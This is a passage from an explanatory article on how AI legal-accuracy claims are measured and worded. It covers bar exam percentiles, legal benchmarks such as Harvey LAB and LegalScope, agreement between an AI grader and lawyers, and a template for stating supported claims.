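Martínez estimated the figures in the last two rows by assuming that scores follow a normal distribution. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the original researchers reject the 68th-percentile figure.

GPT-4's mark for the written section is also uncertain. The researchers who marked its essays included trained lawyers, but they did not report using an official marking scheme. They compared the essays with sample answers from Maryland, and the marks for those answers are unknown. If the essays deserved 9 points fewer, they would fall below the 5th percentile among candidates who passed.

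Even the wording of the prompt made a large difference. GPT-4 got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right when Martínez simply told it to answer the question, and 79.5% when the prompt included detailed instructions and worked examples. Among candidates who passed, those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles.

For someone interested in a particular court, what the exam covers matters more than GPT-4's exact percentile. The Uniform Bar Exam tests general legal principles, not the law of any one state, as Martínez points out. A lawyer in Ohio who read that GPT-4 was in the 90th percentile would have learned little about how well it knew Ohio law, even if the percentile had been right.

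### Legal tests in current model releases

Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4, but developers often publish few legal results when they release them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave scores on dozens of benchmarks, including coding, mathematics and health, but none on law. Its only evidence about legal work was a favourable quotation from Harvey, the legal AI company. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) has sections on coding, cybersecurity and science but none on law. Claude Fable 5's launch figures from June, which CodingFleet reproduces, did include Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark. The model completed 13.3% of the tasks, a result Harvey (2026) called a record.

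OpenAI makes its main legal claim for a separate product, Astra for Law. *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research* (Riley, 2026) reported the first version in September. In November, OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026) announced that an updated version had come first on Harvey LAB-AA, the testing firm Artificial Analysis's version of Harvey's benchmark. The evaluation covered 24 areas of law. OpenAI also calls the product a top performer on a brief-writing test and on Vals AI's legal research test.

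Vals AI runs its own version of Harvey's benchmark, with 120 private tasks that a model must complete using a set of files and no internet access. In *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon came first, completing 27.1% of tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra came 12th out of 44 with 16.3%, and Claude Fable 5.2 completed 5.0%. These results don't contradict OpenAI's, because Astra for Law is a special configuration and Vals AI warns that the two versions of the benchmark are not comparable. But they are still a reason to name the exact product and test instead of claiming a lead in "legal intelligence".

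The scoring rule can change the impression of a model's competence just as much. Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the individual criteria, but a task counts as complete only if the model meets all of them. If a task had 35 criteria and the model had an independent 96.3% chance of meeting each, it would complete the task only 27% of the time (0.963³⁵). An advertiser could therefore call the model 96% accurate, while a critic describing the same work could say it fails almost three quarters of its tasks.

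One model can also score very differently on different legal tests, so a single score does not show its overall accuracy in law. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.5% in Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* (2026), which covers a wide range of legal reasoning tasks. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists scores of 55.3% for legal research and 6.7% on an earlier run of Harvey's benchmark.

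Vals AI breaks down its results by practice area, such as real estate and capital markets, but not by country or court level, so a high score for real estate doesn't show whether a model knows the rules in Texas or Bavaria. Even a test that covers 24 areas of law could be limited to one country.

### The case for a general claim

A serious argument for general claims is that models that are strong in one legal system tend to be strong in others. Identifying the issue, keeping to the facts and applying a rule with its exceptions are useful skills everywhere. If retrieval supplies the local law, these skills may be most of what a model needs. A user in a country without its own test could then choose the model that does best on tests elsewhere.

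*DLawBench* (2026), which tests models on legal consultations under Chinese and US law, supports this view. On the Chinese-law cases, three OpenAI models and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the first four places, ahead of the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6 Max. However, the top model, GPT-5.5, scored only 0.61 out of 1 on the main measure.

The most direct evidence comes from LegalScope, which Han and colleagues released in November 2026 to test whether exam results predict performance on real cases. They used 861 exam questions from the United States, China, the United Kingdom and Australia. A grader based on GPT-5.5 compared each answer with a reference answer and scored it from 0 to 4, and the researchers converted these scores to a scale of 0 to 100.

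The case tasks used 138 legal issues from 56 Chinese judgments, with identifying details removed. Each issue became two prompts, one asking the model to support the court's decision and the other to argue against it, for a total of 276. The models had to find suitable law from memory. The same grader scored the relevance of the law they cited, how well they kept to the facts and instructions, and whether the conclusion followed.

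In one prompt, for example, Qwen3 235B had to defend a court's refusal to order a second expert report in a medical negligence case. It got full marks for citing suitable law. But it added that the first experts had reviewed all the outpatient records and electrocardiograms, which the prompt did not mention. It got 1 point out of 4 for keeping to the facts and instructions. An exam question with a short reference answer might not reveal this kind of error.

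Han and colleagues tested 28 "model groups", counting some models more than once because they ran them with different reasoning settings. The groups included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.5 and Kimi K3, but no Claude models and nothing from the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 generations. The last column below gives the correlation between each set of exam scores and the scores on Chinese cases. A correlation of 1 means the plotted scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

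| Exam questions | Number | Average score | Correlation with case scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 861 | 72.6 | 0.817 |
| United Kingdom | 86 | 82.5 | 0.719 |
| United States | 603 | 74.0 | 0.820 |
| Australia | 78 | 65.7 | 0.760 |
| China | 94 | 60.2 | 0.788 |

Models' scores on US exam questions predicted their performance on Chinese cases about as well as their scores on Chinese exam questions did. This is what one would expect if models differed mainly in general ability rather than in knowledge of a particular country's law.

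Han and colleagues warn that the questions differ in source and format, so the country averages are not a ranking of how well models know each country's law. Scores also varied within the United States, from 70.4 on questions from Georgia's bar exam to 77.4 on material from New York. That gap is almost as large as the one between the US and Australian averages.

The correlation is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.56 to 0.93. It also depends partly on one very weak model, Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 45.6 on the exams and 31.6 on the cases. The correlation is 0.72 when recalculated from the published scores without that model. In a smaller check with 14 model groups, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between case scores and a general Chinese-language test, which fell to −0.52 when they removed the same Llama model.

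Exam scores are therefore less useful for choosing between good models than the headline correlation suggests. Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.3 both scored 74.4 on the exams, but 81.7 and 71.5 on the cases.

### Where the AI grader and the lawyers disagree

To check the AI grader, human reviewers marked the 28 model groups' answers to 80 exam questions. Their marks had a correlation of 0.910 with the grader's. Two Chinese lawyers then marked the answers to ten of the case prompts without knowing which model had written each answer. Their average marks had a correlation of only 0.312 with the grader's.

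Averaging over the ten prompts hides some of this disagreement. The correlation between the AI grader's average mark for each model and the lawyers' was 0.703, compared with 0.841 between the two lawyers. The grader may also favour models from its own family. It gave GPT-5.4 Mini 15 points more than the lawyers did for the same answers, and Gemini 3 Flash about 12 points less. With only ten answers per model, these differences could be due to chance, but Han and colleagues say they cannot rule out a preference for a familiar style.

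The link between exam and case results does not depend entirely on the AI grader, since the published human averages for the two have a correlation of about 0.70 across the 28 model groups. This calculation uses only ten case prompts, but it still supports the view that models that do well on exams tend to do well on cases.

The absolute scores are much less reliable. Han and colleagues revised the marking rules for the cases twice, because the first version was too generous and the second too harsh. On the same 200 answers, the AI grader's average went from 76.8 to 56.3 and then to 71.3, while one lawyer's average was 75.5. The final average of 73.0 for all the case answers therefore depends partly on how strict the researchers made the rules, and it doesn't mean that the models were right 73% of the time.

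### The same order at a lower level

Even a perfect correlation would not show that a model is equally accurate in two places. Suppose that two models answer matched questions about a well-known jurisdiction and a little-known one:

| Model | Well-known jurisdiction | Little-known jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 92% | 62% |
| Weaker | 84% | 54% |

Both models have lost 30 points, and the stronger one's error rate has risen from 8% to 38%. The stronger model is still 8 points ahead, so the ranking doesn't show the drop. If 28 models each lost 30 points, the correlation between the two sets of scores would still be exactly 1.

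In Alrajeh's test, all three models scored far lower on the Saudi data protection law than on the EU's, but their ranking stayed the same. A buyer could have used the EU scores to pick the best of the three for Saudi Arabia, but not to decide whether that model was good enough to use there.

Model rankings can also change with the task. In Taiwan, one of the weakest models on the exams was the best at predicting prison terms. Published rankings are useful for drawing up a shortlist when there is no local test, but deciding to rely on a model requires local results for the task it will be used for.

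### How to word a claim

A supported claim should name the task, the law, the court level, the date, the tools and the uncertainty. It can follow this form:

> In [month and year], [model and version], using [tools], correctly completed [number] of [number] tasks of [this kind] under [jurisdiction's law] at [court level]. The 95% interval is [range].

"Tools" includes any search system, legal database or special instructions, since changing the prompt alone considerably changed GPT-4's bar exam result. Anyone making the claim should also state who marked the answers and, if the figure combines several strata, how they were weighted.

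A claim about rank can be shorter, but it still needs to include the test's name. "Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence" could become "In November 2026, Astra for Law ranked first on Harvey LAB-AA, which covers 24 areas of law." Before relying on the product in a particular court, a buyer should ask for the score, its margin of error, the tools used, and which jurisdictions and court levels the tasks covered.

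Now suppose that the Lyon advice centre has tested its system and wants to write on its website, "Our AI assistant gives accurate legal answers." With invented results, the supported version might be:

> In November 2026, we tested our assistant (version 2.1) on 100 questions from tenants about French residential leases. The questions concerned disputes that would go to a court of first instance. The assistant searched French statutes and published judgments, and two housing lawyers marked its answers. It answered 88 questions correctly (95% interval 80% to 93%). We have not tested it on appeals, commercial leases or the law of other countries.

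Few tenants with an eviction notice will read all of that, so the centre could put a shorter notice beside every answer, with a link to the full text: "This tool is for questions about renting a home in France. In our test, about one answer in eight was wrong. Check any deadline with an adviser before you rely on it."
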